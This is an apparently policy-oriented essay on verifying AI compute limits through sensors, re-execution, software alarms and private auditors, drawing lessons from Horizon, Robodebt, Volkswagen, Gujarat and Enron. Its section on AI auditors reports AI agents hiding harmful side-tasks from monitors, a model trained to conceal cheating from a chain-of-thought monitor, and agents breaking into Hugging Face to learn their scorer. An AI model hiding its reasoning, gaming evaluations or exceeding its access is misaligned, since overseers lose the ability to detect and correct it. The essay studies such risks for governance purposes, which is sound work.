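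The system also needs people to watch who enters the data centre, guard the perimeter and make sure nobody rewires the taps. Cankaya assumes continuous physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or vetted guards, because seals and other tamper-evident devices are unlikely to be enough against a capable state.

Cankaya has more ambitious rules in mind than a limit on training compute, such as a ban on using unapproved models, and doubts that a total FLOP count would reveal enough about covert development. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related system that also combines recorded traffic with re-execution. The system measures how well a permitted computation predicts the outputs that left the servers. The better the prediction, the less information from a hidden workload the outputs can carry.

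### How accurate must the sensors be?

If the monitor measures computing activity at the example site to within 5%, about 1,000 of the 20,000 chips could be doing undeclared work and the discrepancy would still fall within the margin of error. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

- Speed of the hidden chips: 1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second
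- Time to the threshold: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^17) = 250 million seconds, or about 2,900 days

The 1,000 chips hidden at one site would probably be obsolete before they reached the threshold. But a state or large company with twenty such sites could take 1,000 chips from each and, if it linked all 20,000 efficiently, reach the threshold in about 145 days. Because each site would pass if judged separately, the monitor has to add up the unexplained computing at all the sites that one party controls.

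The kind of error determines whether adding up the sites' readings exposes the cheat. If the errors are random and independent, readings that are too high will partly cancel those that are too low. With a typical error of 1,000 chips at each of 20 sites, the typical error in the total is about 4,500 chips (1,000 times the square root of 20). A cheat that used 1,000 chips at every site would raise the total by 20,000, which would stand out clearly.

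Errors that all the sites share do not cancel out. All the meters might come from a faulty batch, or the monitor might underestimate how efficiently the operator runs its chips everywhere. If every reading is 5% too low, hidden work of that size goes undetected both at each site and in the total. The twenty sites together supply about 3.5 billion chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 2% of that. Ruling out such a run over a year would therefore require a shared error below 2%, or below 0.4% with 100 sites.

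The legal threshold matters just as much. The 1,000 hidden chips at a single site would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in only about 290 days. Baker and colleagues expect methods that monitor chips from outside to work best in the early years of an agreement, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capabilities from less compute.

Other methods can narrow the gap left by the sensors. Chips at twenty sites have to exchange a lot of data to train one model, and taps at the edge of each site would record it. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of, for example, 128 chips, to leave enough capacity for a model's answers but not for the much larger flow needed for training. Re-execution would help if the operator used false log entries to hide the work. If these made up 5% of the chip-hours across the twenty sites, 59 random checks would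 have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

### What has anyone built?

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they examined needed years of research before use. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) was somewhat more optimistic, concluding that monitoring data centres could be possible within a few years, given a serious effort to install special-purpose hardware and build a data centre that both sides could verify. Cankaya's design goal is a system that uses existing technology and takes weeks or months to deploy, but nobody has yet built the whole system.

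*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two pilot projects that were under way in 2026. In one, Amodo is combining network taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. In the other, the start-up Lucid Computing is fitting monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. The post gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate for either project, and success on a few racks would not show that the equipment works across thousands of servers.

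| Method | Deployed commercially | Prototype or pilot | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Secure boot; secure processing of confidential data | Basic workload certificates; confidential safety tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Complete certificates that a hostile state cannot forge |
| Network taps | Traffic recording at stock exchanges and telecoms companies | Amodo's taps on AI servers | Full-scale monitoring with taps that rivals can both rely on |
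| Analog sensors | Electricity meters | AI classification of power and activity records | Reliable compute accounting when the operator is cheating |
| Re-execution | None for compute rules | Amodo's pilot; Cankaya's exact simulation of a small model | Shared clusters for rival states |

The commercial products work well enough in ordinary use, but ordinary use seldom involves a government, a chip designer and a data centre operator working together to deceive the monitor. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the research problems specific to this kind of collusion were receiving little or no attention.

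### Would machines do better than inspectors?

Automated systems would have a clear advantage in coverage because taps and meters can record activity when no auditor is on site. The monitor can also recheck old records as software improves, so a cheat would have to fool today's tests and also anticipate future ones.

Automated monitoring can also help keep an operator's information confidential. A human inspector who reads the operator's training code may remember it and later work for a competitor. A program can examine the same code and release only a pass or a fail. Baker and colleagues point out that an AI auditor could adapt its tests as a person would and then have its memory wiped, though they were unsure when AI systems would be reliable enough for this. But monitoring equipment creates a new risk for the operator, because a sensor could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage.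 Both sides would need to examine the design and take apart a random sample of the devices.

Software can apply the same test to every company, but the test may be harder for some to pass. A company with less skilled engineers will get less work out of its chips and have more chip-hours to account for. A laboratory that uses AI chips for weather simulations may also have trouble passing, because a method designed to check AI training may not work on its code. Both cases would require exceptions, and someone would have to decide who gets them.

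Automation also shifts trust to people who may be less visible than inspectors. Attestation depends on chip designers and factories, and some network taps would need help from the companies that make switches. Baker and colleagues estimate that close monitoring could require one device for every AI chip in a data centre, which would mean making and installing millions of them. An installer could leave one cable untapped, and the hashes would not show the gap. Cankaya suggests using inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another.

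Taps and meters would also miss undeclared buildings like the four in the earlier example. Chips that ran only with the monitor's permission could in theory close this gap, but they would need security that does not yet exist, and whoever controlled the permissions could switch off a rival's data centres.

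## What goes wrong when software findings are treated as proof?

Suppose the taps, meters and signed chip logs all work, and a program uses their data to decide each day whether a site has broken the rule. If violations are rare, even a very accurate program will raise far more false alarms than real ones, so an agency that treated every alarm as proof would mostly punish honest operators.

### One real alarm in a hundred

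Suppose the program checks 1,000 sites every day for a year, and one site-day in 10,000 involves a violation. The program catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the site-days without one.

- Site-days checked: 1,000 × 365 = 365,000
- Violations: 365,000 ÷ 10,000 = 36.5
- Real alarms: 36.5 × 0.99 = about 36
- False alarms: 364,963.5 × 0.01 = about 3,650

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, although the program gives the right answer 99% of the time. There are roughly 10,000 compliant site-days for every violation, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false alarms per violation. That rate would have to fall to 0.01% for about half the alarms to be real.

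A second test with the same error rates as the first can achieve the same improvement if it examines only the site-days that the first one flagged, but the result depends on whether the two tests make the same mistakes.

| Tests used | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 36 | 3,650 | 1% |
| Both tests, with unrelated errors | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Both tests, when half the false alarms have a cause that fools both | 36 | 1,843 | 2% |

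The three inspection teams in the earlier example could make about 75 visits a year. They would need 49 years to follow up a year's alarms from the first test, but only about a year to visit all 72 sites that failed two unrelated tests. If both tests used data from the same badly calibrated meter, the second test would hardly reduce the teams' work.

The same sites may also trigger false alarms repeatedly. A laboratory that uses AI chips for weather simulations might trigger one every day, and ten such laboratories would account for all 3,650 false alarms. Each laboratory's 365 alarms would have the same innocent cause, but an official who saw them might think the case against it was overwhelming.

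### The Post Office's Horizon system

The British Post Office made this kind of mistake with Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system that it began installing in its branches in 1999. Postmasters ran most branches under contract. When Horizon showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office held the postmaster liable for the money and often prosecuted.

Many of the shortfalls did not exist. The official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that bugs could create false losses. Senior Post Office staff also knew or should have known, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as the system arrived.

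The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence. When the inquiry reported, about 10,000 people had eligible claims for compensation. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. The inquiry's chair could not establish the cause of these deaths but did not rule out a connection.

A criminal trial should be a second, independent test of an accusation. The inquiry found only 50 to 60 people whom prosecutors had charged but failed to convict, though it said there may have been more. One reason the trials caught so few errors is that English courts presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Defendants therefore had to find evidence of faults in a system that the Post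 Office controlled. The Post Office had argued for the change in the law that freed it from having to prove Horizon reliable, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*.

The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites reports of more than 900 convictions of subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. That is an increase from about eight a year to more than 50. Horizon might have been exposing thefts that older accounting methods had missed, but such a sudden increase should have led the Post Office to test that explanation against the possibility of a software fault.

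The institution did more damage than the faulty code. If it had investigated complaints, it could have corrected the accounts and repaid the money. Parliament did not quash the convictions until May 2024.

Horizon may not have been the first such failure. Narinder Aujla ran a branch that used Capture, an earlier accounting program, and in 1998 a court sentenced him to four months in prison for theft after he could not explain losses of £10,000. The Post Office's helpline had told him to carry the losses over to the next week, and each time he did, the total grew. The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC* notes that consultants had identified several faults in the program in a 1997 report for another sub-postmaster's solicitors. The commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent Aujla's case to the Court of Appeal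 in November 2026.

Large AI companies could defend themselves better than postmasters could, because they have their own logs, engineers and lawyers. A university laboratory or a small cloud provider might do no better than the postmasters did. The UK Government warns that requiring prosecutors to prove that every computer device works correctly could slow down trials, since digital evidence is common in fraud and rape cases. This is less of a concern for compute rules, because a compute monitor would bring few cases and would have time to prove in each one that its software was working.

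### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt shows that software can do what its designers intended and still produce false accusations. From 2015 the Australian government used it to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

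Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while she was unemployed. The software would spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It would then calculate that she had A$13,000 in undeclared income and owed money to the government.

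The arithmetic is correct, but the rule is wrong for anyone whose income varies, as it often does for people who claim benefits for part of a year. Government staff used to do more to check discrepancies before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the software's conclusion, sometimes with payslips several years old.

In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way might be unlawful.

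The main fault was therefore in the rule the software applied. Officials made matters worse by continuing to use it after the legal warning and after recipients had begun to complain. Neither better programmers nor a second program applying the same rule would have helped.

A compute monitor could make a similar mistake by assuming that every site used its chips equally efficiently. If it also treated unexplained chip-hours as evidence of a hidden run, it would accuse honest but inefficient operators even when every meter was accurate. These operators could rebut the accusation only if they knew the assumed efficiency, so the monitor would have to publish it.

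### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen cheated an official emissions test by designing its cars to recognise it. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software for this purpose in about 482,000 diesel cars. During a laboratory test, a car sits on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds. The software detected these conditions from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

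Researchers from West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but California's regulators tested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted what it had done only when regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. It pleaded guilty to three federal crimes in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

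The fault lay with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote the deceptive code, and with a test procedure so predictable that a car's software could detect it. The laboratory instruments worked, and the emissions limit was not the problem. The regulators had relied on that procedure for years, but unlike the Post Office, they investigated when they saw conflicting evidence.

An operator that knew how a monitor classified power readings could similarly make a training run look like inference. The monitor might then catch almost none of this operator's violations, even if it had caught 99% of violations in ordinary test cases. Re-executing random pieces of work is harder to prepare for, because the operator does not know in advance which pieces the monitor will choose.

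### Could AI models do the auditing?

A fixed program can compare a power reading with a threshold, while an AI model could also read engineers' messages, inspect training code and notice that an explanation does not fit the logs. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that AI systems will be able to do much of the work of complying with regulation cheaply, including running safety tests, writing transparency reports, watching for incidents and corresponding with regulators. They say they generally disagree about how heavily to regulate AI, but they agree that cheaper compliance would make that choice less stark.

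Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger", which delays a law until software can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a law against the unauthorised export of AI models that would help a novice to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable testing tool existed. The tool would have to satisfy four conditions:

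- It can determine whether the law covers a model.
- Its miss rate and false-alarm rate are each no more than 1%.
- It is available to all regulated firms on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per model.
- It produces a summary that people can easily understand and review.

Suppose, for illustration, that the tool checks 1,000 models and the law covers ten of them. With the same error limits as in the example with 1,000 sites, it would flag about ten covered models and about ten others, so about half of its positive findings would be wrong. Its negative findings would be much more reliable, because only about one in 10,000 would be wrong on average. A regulator could reasonably use such a tool to decide which models need no further examination, but not to decide which firms to punish.

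The trigger also creates conflicting incentives. O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to encourage companies to build compliance tools, because there would be a market for them. But some of the companies best able to build a tool are AI developers that the law would regulate, and they could postpone the law by not building it. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the law could take effect too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the tools do.

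O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that firms that properly use an approved tool could face fewer inspections, or that the law could presume they had complied unless someone proved otherwise. A presumption in favour of software helped to convict innocent people in the Horizon cases, and here it could protect firms that had broken the rules. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny the protection to a firm that manipulated the tool or gave it incomplete information, but an agency would need evidence from outside the tool to discover this, and fewer inspections would make that evidence harder to obtain.

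Some tasks would remain difficult or impossible to automate. O'Keefe and Frazier note that an AI agent cannot physically guard a data centre, that some safety tests require human testers, and that software cannot shorten a mandatory six-month waiting period. They also think people should keep many government tasks. Their argument is mainly about the cost of compliance. Even if a tool makes compliance cheaper, an operator that runs it on data the operator has selected is still doing a form of self-reporting.

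*SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether AI models are accurate enough to act as auditors. AI agents carried out ordinary computer tasks, some of which included a secret harmful objective, and other AI models rated how suspicious the records of that work looked. Given one harmful record and one harmless one, the best model would rate the harmful record as more suspicious about 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

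That is well short of what a compute monitor would need. If the suspicion scores for harmful and harmless records followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged only 1% of harmless records would catch slightly less than a quarter of the harmful ones. At the 1,000 sites, it would produce about eight real alarms a year and 3,650 false ones. Data-centre logs differ from the records in the experiment. Newer models may also be better reviewers, but they may be better at hiding what they are doing too.

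Training can make concealment worse. Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that an AI monitor could often detect cheating by a more capable model if it could read that model's written reasoning. When they trained the more capable model to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to cheat without mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. AI agents may also look for information about how they are tested. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents which broke into the AI company Hugging Face seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked.

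Using a second AI model as a check may help less than a calculation that assumes unrelated errors would suggest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Measuring power use or re-running the computation would probably be a better second test than having another model read the same log.

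### Who answers for an error?

Suppose an AI auditor wrongly reports a hidden training run, and an agency shuts the site down for a month. The agency says it relied on the error rates the software vendor promised. The vendor says the site's operator supplied incomplete logs. The operator says it supplied everything the agency's instructions required. Each explanation may be partly true, but the site has lost a month's income.

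The same thing can happen when the auditor misses a violation. The operator can say it used an approved tool, the vendor can say the operator concealed something, and the agency can say the law required it to presume compliance.

Horizon's aftermath shows how long such disputes can take to settle. By the end of September 2026, the compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Nation.Cymru reports that Fujitsu had acknowledged a "moral obligation" to contribute but had made no interim payment and agreed to no figure. The Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported that in June 2026 the chair of a parliamentary committee complained that the company had still not said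 how much it would pay or when.

Individual responsibility has taken even longer to establish. The first prosecutions based on Horizon data began in 2000. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives had interviewed 12 suspects but had not yet submitted files for a decision on charges. They estimated they would need 210 investigators to finish the files by late 2027 or early 2028, but they had 135.

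A compute rule could reduce this problem by assigning responsibility before anyone installs the software. One possible division follows who is best placed to prevent each error:

- The vendor is responsible for the program's design and must tell the agency and audited parties about every defect it discovers. It pays for harm that results from a defect it concealed.
- The data-centre operator is responsible for the completeness of its logs and for any tampering with meters.
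- The agency is responsible for the rule it asks the software to apply, for the alarm threshold it chooses and for the decision to act on an alarm.

A wrongly accused operator should be able to claim compensation from the agency, which could then recover the money from the vendor if the vendor was at fault. Otherwise the operator might have to spend years proving which part of somebody else's system had failed. Liability would also give the agency a financial reason to investigate complaints about the software.

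Requiring a human official to approve each accusation would not be enough. The Post Office had human investigators, who interviewed suspects and still relied on Horizon's figures. An official can check a finding properly only with the original data, a list of the software's known defects, enough time to consider other explanations and the freedom to reject the finding. The accused operator also needs the data and the list of defects to have any chance on appeal.

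## Can a private auditor be independent of the company that pays it?

Checking a monitoring program's findings requires people who can read chip logs, and a private audit firm can often hire them faster than a government agency can. But the company being audited usually pays the firm. In several older industries, auditors paid this way reported what their customers wanted to hear. In a large experiment in India, most of the false reports disappeared when someone other than the audited company chose the auditors, paid them and checked their work.

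### Why use private firms at all?

In the earlier example, an agency with three inspection teams could make about 75 visits a year to 100 sites. Visiting every site once a quarter would take 400 visits a year, or 16 teams. The agency would need a much bigger budget to hire 13 more teams, and it might have to dismiss them if the law changed. Private firms could move engineers over from related work, such as testing data centres for security flaws, and move them back when demand fell.

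Audit firms can also pay more than government agencies. An engineer who has run large training jobs can earn far more at an AI company than most government pay scales allow. An audit firm can come closer to that salary and add the cost to its fee.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for having private organisations, both companies and non-profits, audit the most capable AI systems. They don't want to rely on AI companies to grade their own work, or to rely entirely on governments to have enough expertise, staff and agility. Some of them have a stake in this, because their employers include UL Solutions, a testing company, and several organisations that evaluate AI models. But their argument about government capacity is plausible, because public bodies add staff slowly.

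The argument from competition is weaker, because competition rewards firms that please their customers, and an operator may prefer a quick, lenient audit to a thorough one. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) cites earlier research that found auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition, when the audited company paid them, and when they could sell it other services. Competition could still improve compute audits if the customer were a regulator or treaty body that wanted to find violations.

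### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has used private pollution auditors since 1996. An auditor measures a factory's air and water pollution three times a year and sends a yearly report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years to test an alternative. Their sample was 473 industrial plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system changed four things:

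- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, set high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random 20% of the audited plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors received a bonus for accurate reports.

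The repeat measurements, called back-checks, gave the researchers readings that were close to correct. J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, explains that the auditors and back-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures. Differences in equipment were therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between their readings.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. About 29% of their readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. For particulates, the fine matter in smoke, they reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were. If every violation they reported was real, they missed about 88% of the plants over the particulate limit. Some auditors had apparently reported measurements they never took.

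Auditors in the new system falsely reported about 6% of readings as within the limit, compared with 29% under the old system, a reduction of about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems, and they too made fewer false reports under the new one. The auditors evidently knew how to measure pollution and reported it more truthfully when their incentives changed.

Average pollution also fell at plants in the new system, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average). The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear action by the regulator. More accurate audits might have reduced pollution less if the regulator had ignored them.

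This is unusually strong evidence that the old arrangement caused false reports, because the plants that left it were chosen at random. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors randomly, paying them centrally, back-checking their work or raising their fees. A government that copied only the random assignment of auditors might get a much smaller improvement.

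The findings reached regulators. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* attributes this to the researchers' long-term work with Indian agencies and to clear recommendations based on the results. The Gujarat board began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

These reforms could be less effective for compute audits than for pollution audits. A factory chimney usually emits similar smoke a few weeks later, so a second team can repeat the measurement. But once a training run has ended and the operator has deleted the model, there is nothing left to measure. A back-check would therefore require records from the time of the run, such as power readings and the hashes that network taps collect. If the first auditor kept the only copy, a dishonest one could alter it before the back-check.

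More money is also at stake in compute audits. A Gujarati factory was trying to avoid the cost of pollution control and perhaps a penalty, and its auditor's fee was small. The operator in the earlier collusion example would gain $500 million by hiding one run. Reforms that remove an auditor's ordinary reasons to be lenient may not stop it from taking a very large bribe.

### Who finds fewer violations in factories?

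Short and colleagues analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply multinational companies. One large auditing firm did all the audits, which covered nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The supplier paid for some audits, and the multinational that bought its goods paid for others.

Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

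Unlike the Gujarat researchers, Short and colleagues had no independent back-checks to show how many violations each factory had. Suppliers that pay for their own audits might have better working conditions, and a factory might have fixed its problems by the time an auditor returned. The results are therefore weaker evidence of bias on their own, but they agree with the experiment on the effect of payment, though they come from a very different industry.

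The result on returning auditors suggests that an auditor can become less strict even if no one offers her money. Short and colleagues argue that people tend to look for the problems they found last time and may develop comfortable relationships with the managers they meet on each visit. At a data centre, an auditor who accepted the operator's explanation of an odd power reading in her first year might not question it in her third, whereas the operator would have to persuade a new auditor.

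Buyers have a reason to pay for strict factory audits, because a scandal at a supplier can damage their reputation. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that received a certificate for good working conditions in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of its workers. Some could not escape because the emergency exits were locked and the windows were barred. After such disasters, journalists and campaigners often focus on the brands that bought the goods.

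An equivalent buyer for compute audits is harder to find. A customer that rents chips to run a chatbot loses little if another customer secretly trains a forbidden model in the same building. Investors and insurers could lose money if the operator were caught, but they might profit if it were not. A government or treaty body would therefore probably have to be the buyer.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

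The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had audited it since 1985. The month before the collapse, Enron admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, partly by using partnerships to keep losses and debts out of its accounts.

In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which together were well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. Andersen would have passed an independence test based on a client's share of the whole firm's income, but the account mattered greatly to the Houston partners who managed it. When Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to consider whether to keep Enron as a client, they discussed the possibility of its fees reaching $100 million a year.

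Andersen had internal checks on its local partners, but Enron could influence who carried them out. Carl Bass, one of the firm's accounting experts, had the competence and access to see a problem, and he objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen removed him from work on the account after Enron complained.

A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002 because its staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed. A penalty that destroys a firm may do little to deter a partner who thinks exposure is unlikely and whose income depends on keeping one client.

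Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, required the lead partner on each account to rotate every five years, and set up a public board to inspect audit firms. The audited company still pays the auditor, but the act requires a committee of its independent directors to do the hiring.

### TÜV Rheinland and PIP's breast implants

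Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone that regulators had not approved for medical use. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. European law at the time required a manufacturer to have its quality system approved by a "notified body", a certification organisation authorised by a national government. PIP chose and paid the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body.

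Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP, all announced in advance. PIP's staff hid the unapproved silicone and showed the auditors false records. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records in those years. After surgeons reported that many implants were rupturing, French government inspectors visited the factory in March 2010 and found the industrial silicone. A court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

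TÜV Rheinland maintained that it was a victim of PIP's deception. French courts disagreed for years about whether it was liable. In a case that began in Germany, a patient argued that auditors could have discovered the fraud by reading PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records, but had to investigate if they had evidence that a product might break the rules.

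Payment is less clearly the cause of the failure here than in Gujarat. A public inspector who made announced visits and read only the documents PIP had prepared might also have missed the fraud. But a certification company that competes for customers has little reason to make expensive checks that the law does not require, and a manufacturer with something to hide has a reason to avoid a certifier that insists on them. EU law now requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

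The patient's argument about invoices applies almost directly to compute. An auditor at PIP could have compared the amount of approved silicone the company bought with the number of implants it sold, and an auditor at a data centre can compare the available chip-hours with the work the operator declares. Both comparisons use records that the company keeps for other reasons, which makes them harder to falsify consistently. If its contract let it read only the training log, a compute auditor would be in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland.

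### What would make a private auditor more independent?

The strongest evidence favours taking the choice of auditor away from the audited company. In the earlier example, a firm that expected ten more years of $2 million fees had a reason to stay silent even without a bribe. If a regulator drew the firm's next assignment at random, an adverse finding would not cost it that income. The operator could still offer a bribe, so repeat audits would remain necessary. Announcing each assignment shortly before the audit would also give the operator less time to approach the auditor.

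Pooling audit fees through a regulator would complete the separation between auditors and the companies they audit. Suppose the regulator collected enough from all 100 sites to audit each one at $2 million per audit and to repeat 20 of the audits as a check. The total would be $240 million a year, or $120 per chip if every site had 20,000 chips. That is about 0.4% of the price of an Nvidia H100, at the $30,000 per chip implied by the replacement estimate that Baker and colleagues used. Cost is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to pooling, though operators would object to paying for audits whose price they could not negotiate.

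Random assignment works best with many auditors. Suppose only five firms have the skill to audit a large AI data centre, and three of them do consulting work for its operator. That leaves two eligible firms, so the operator can guess the result of the draw half the time. It could also remove a strict firm from the list by hiring it as a consultant. To prevent this, a regulator could require firms to choose between auditing data centres and advising the companies that run them. Some firms would choose consulting, which would leave fewer auditors in the market.

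A ban on consulting would also prevent a firm from judging its own work, as it would if it helped an operator design its record-keeping and later audited the records. Andersen's fees from Enron show how selling other services can give an auditor more to lose by offending a client. The ban should cover affiliated companies and promises of future work, since otherwise an operator could reward the auditor a year later.

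Rotation is harder to design. The factory study found that auditors reported more violations when they had more experience and training, but fewer when they returned to a place they had already audited. A sensible compromise is to keep auditors in the profession but move them between sites. At a large data centre, an entirely new team might spend much of its visit learning how the network is arranged, so a regulator could replace half the team each year. Rotation also makes confidentiality harder to protect, because more people learn each operator's secrets.

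Liability gives an auditor a reason to look harder, as long as the auditor can pay damages and victims can prove their case. An operator hiding a $500 million run could easily offer a small auditor a bribe that outweighs the threat of a fine, which the firm would escape by going bankrupt. Compulsory insurance would help, and the insurer would have its own reason to ask how the audits were done. Very large penalties can leave too few auditors. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the number of big accounting firms from five to four, and regulators may hesitate to close a firm if only two or three can audit AI data centres.

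Accreditation is mainly evidence that a firm is competent. An accrediting body can test whether a firm can distinguish training from inference in sample logs, and can remove a firm that makes false reports. But accreditation does little to change the firm's incentives if nobody repeats the firm's work. TÜV Rheinland had government authorisation when it approved PIP's quality system, and Gujarat's regulator had approved the auditors who reported false readings.

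### Who would choose and pay the AI auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for auditor independence than most existing arrangements have. These include mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people moving between AI companies and audit firms in either direction. They also recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. They are less definite about payment, saying that alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies should be "urgently explored".

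The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. It describes the first as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the second level, its near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. A compute auditor looking for a deliberately hidden run needs something close to the fourth level, at least to establish what the chips were doing.

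The proposal would give auditors access to several sources of evidence, including staff interviews, information about training and a company's "compute allocation", meaning how it divides its computing power between projects. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction. They would also test compliance with applicable regulations, which could include a compute rule if a legislature passed one. The auditors would then need new skills, because accounting for 175 million chip-hours is very different from judging whether a model might help a hacker.

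AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. Such a standard can help an evaluator refuse a contract that would let the company control its conclusions. But the company still decides whether to hire an evaluator and which one to approach.

California has gone further by passing two laws, though neither requires an audit. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, directs the Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency designates as expert in assessing AI risks. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets the company being assessed pay them "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The agency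 can develop procedures to suspend an organisation for conflicts of interest or for misrepresentations in its reports.

The ban on payment by result blocks the most direct kind of influence, but it does not stop a company from hiring a different auditor next year because it disliked this year's report. Gujarat's original system could have satisfied California's rule on payment and still produced the same false reports.

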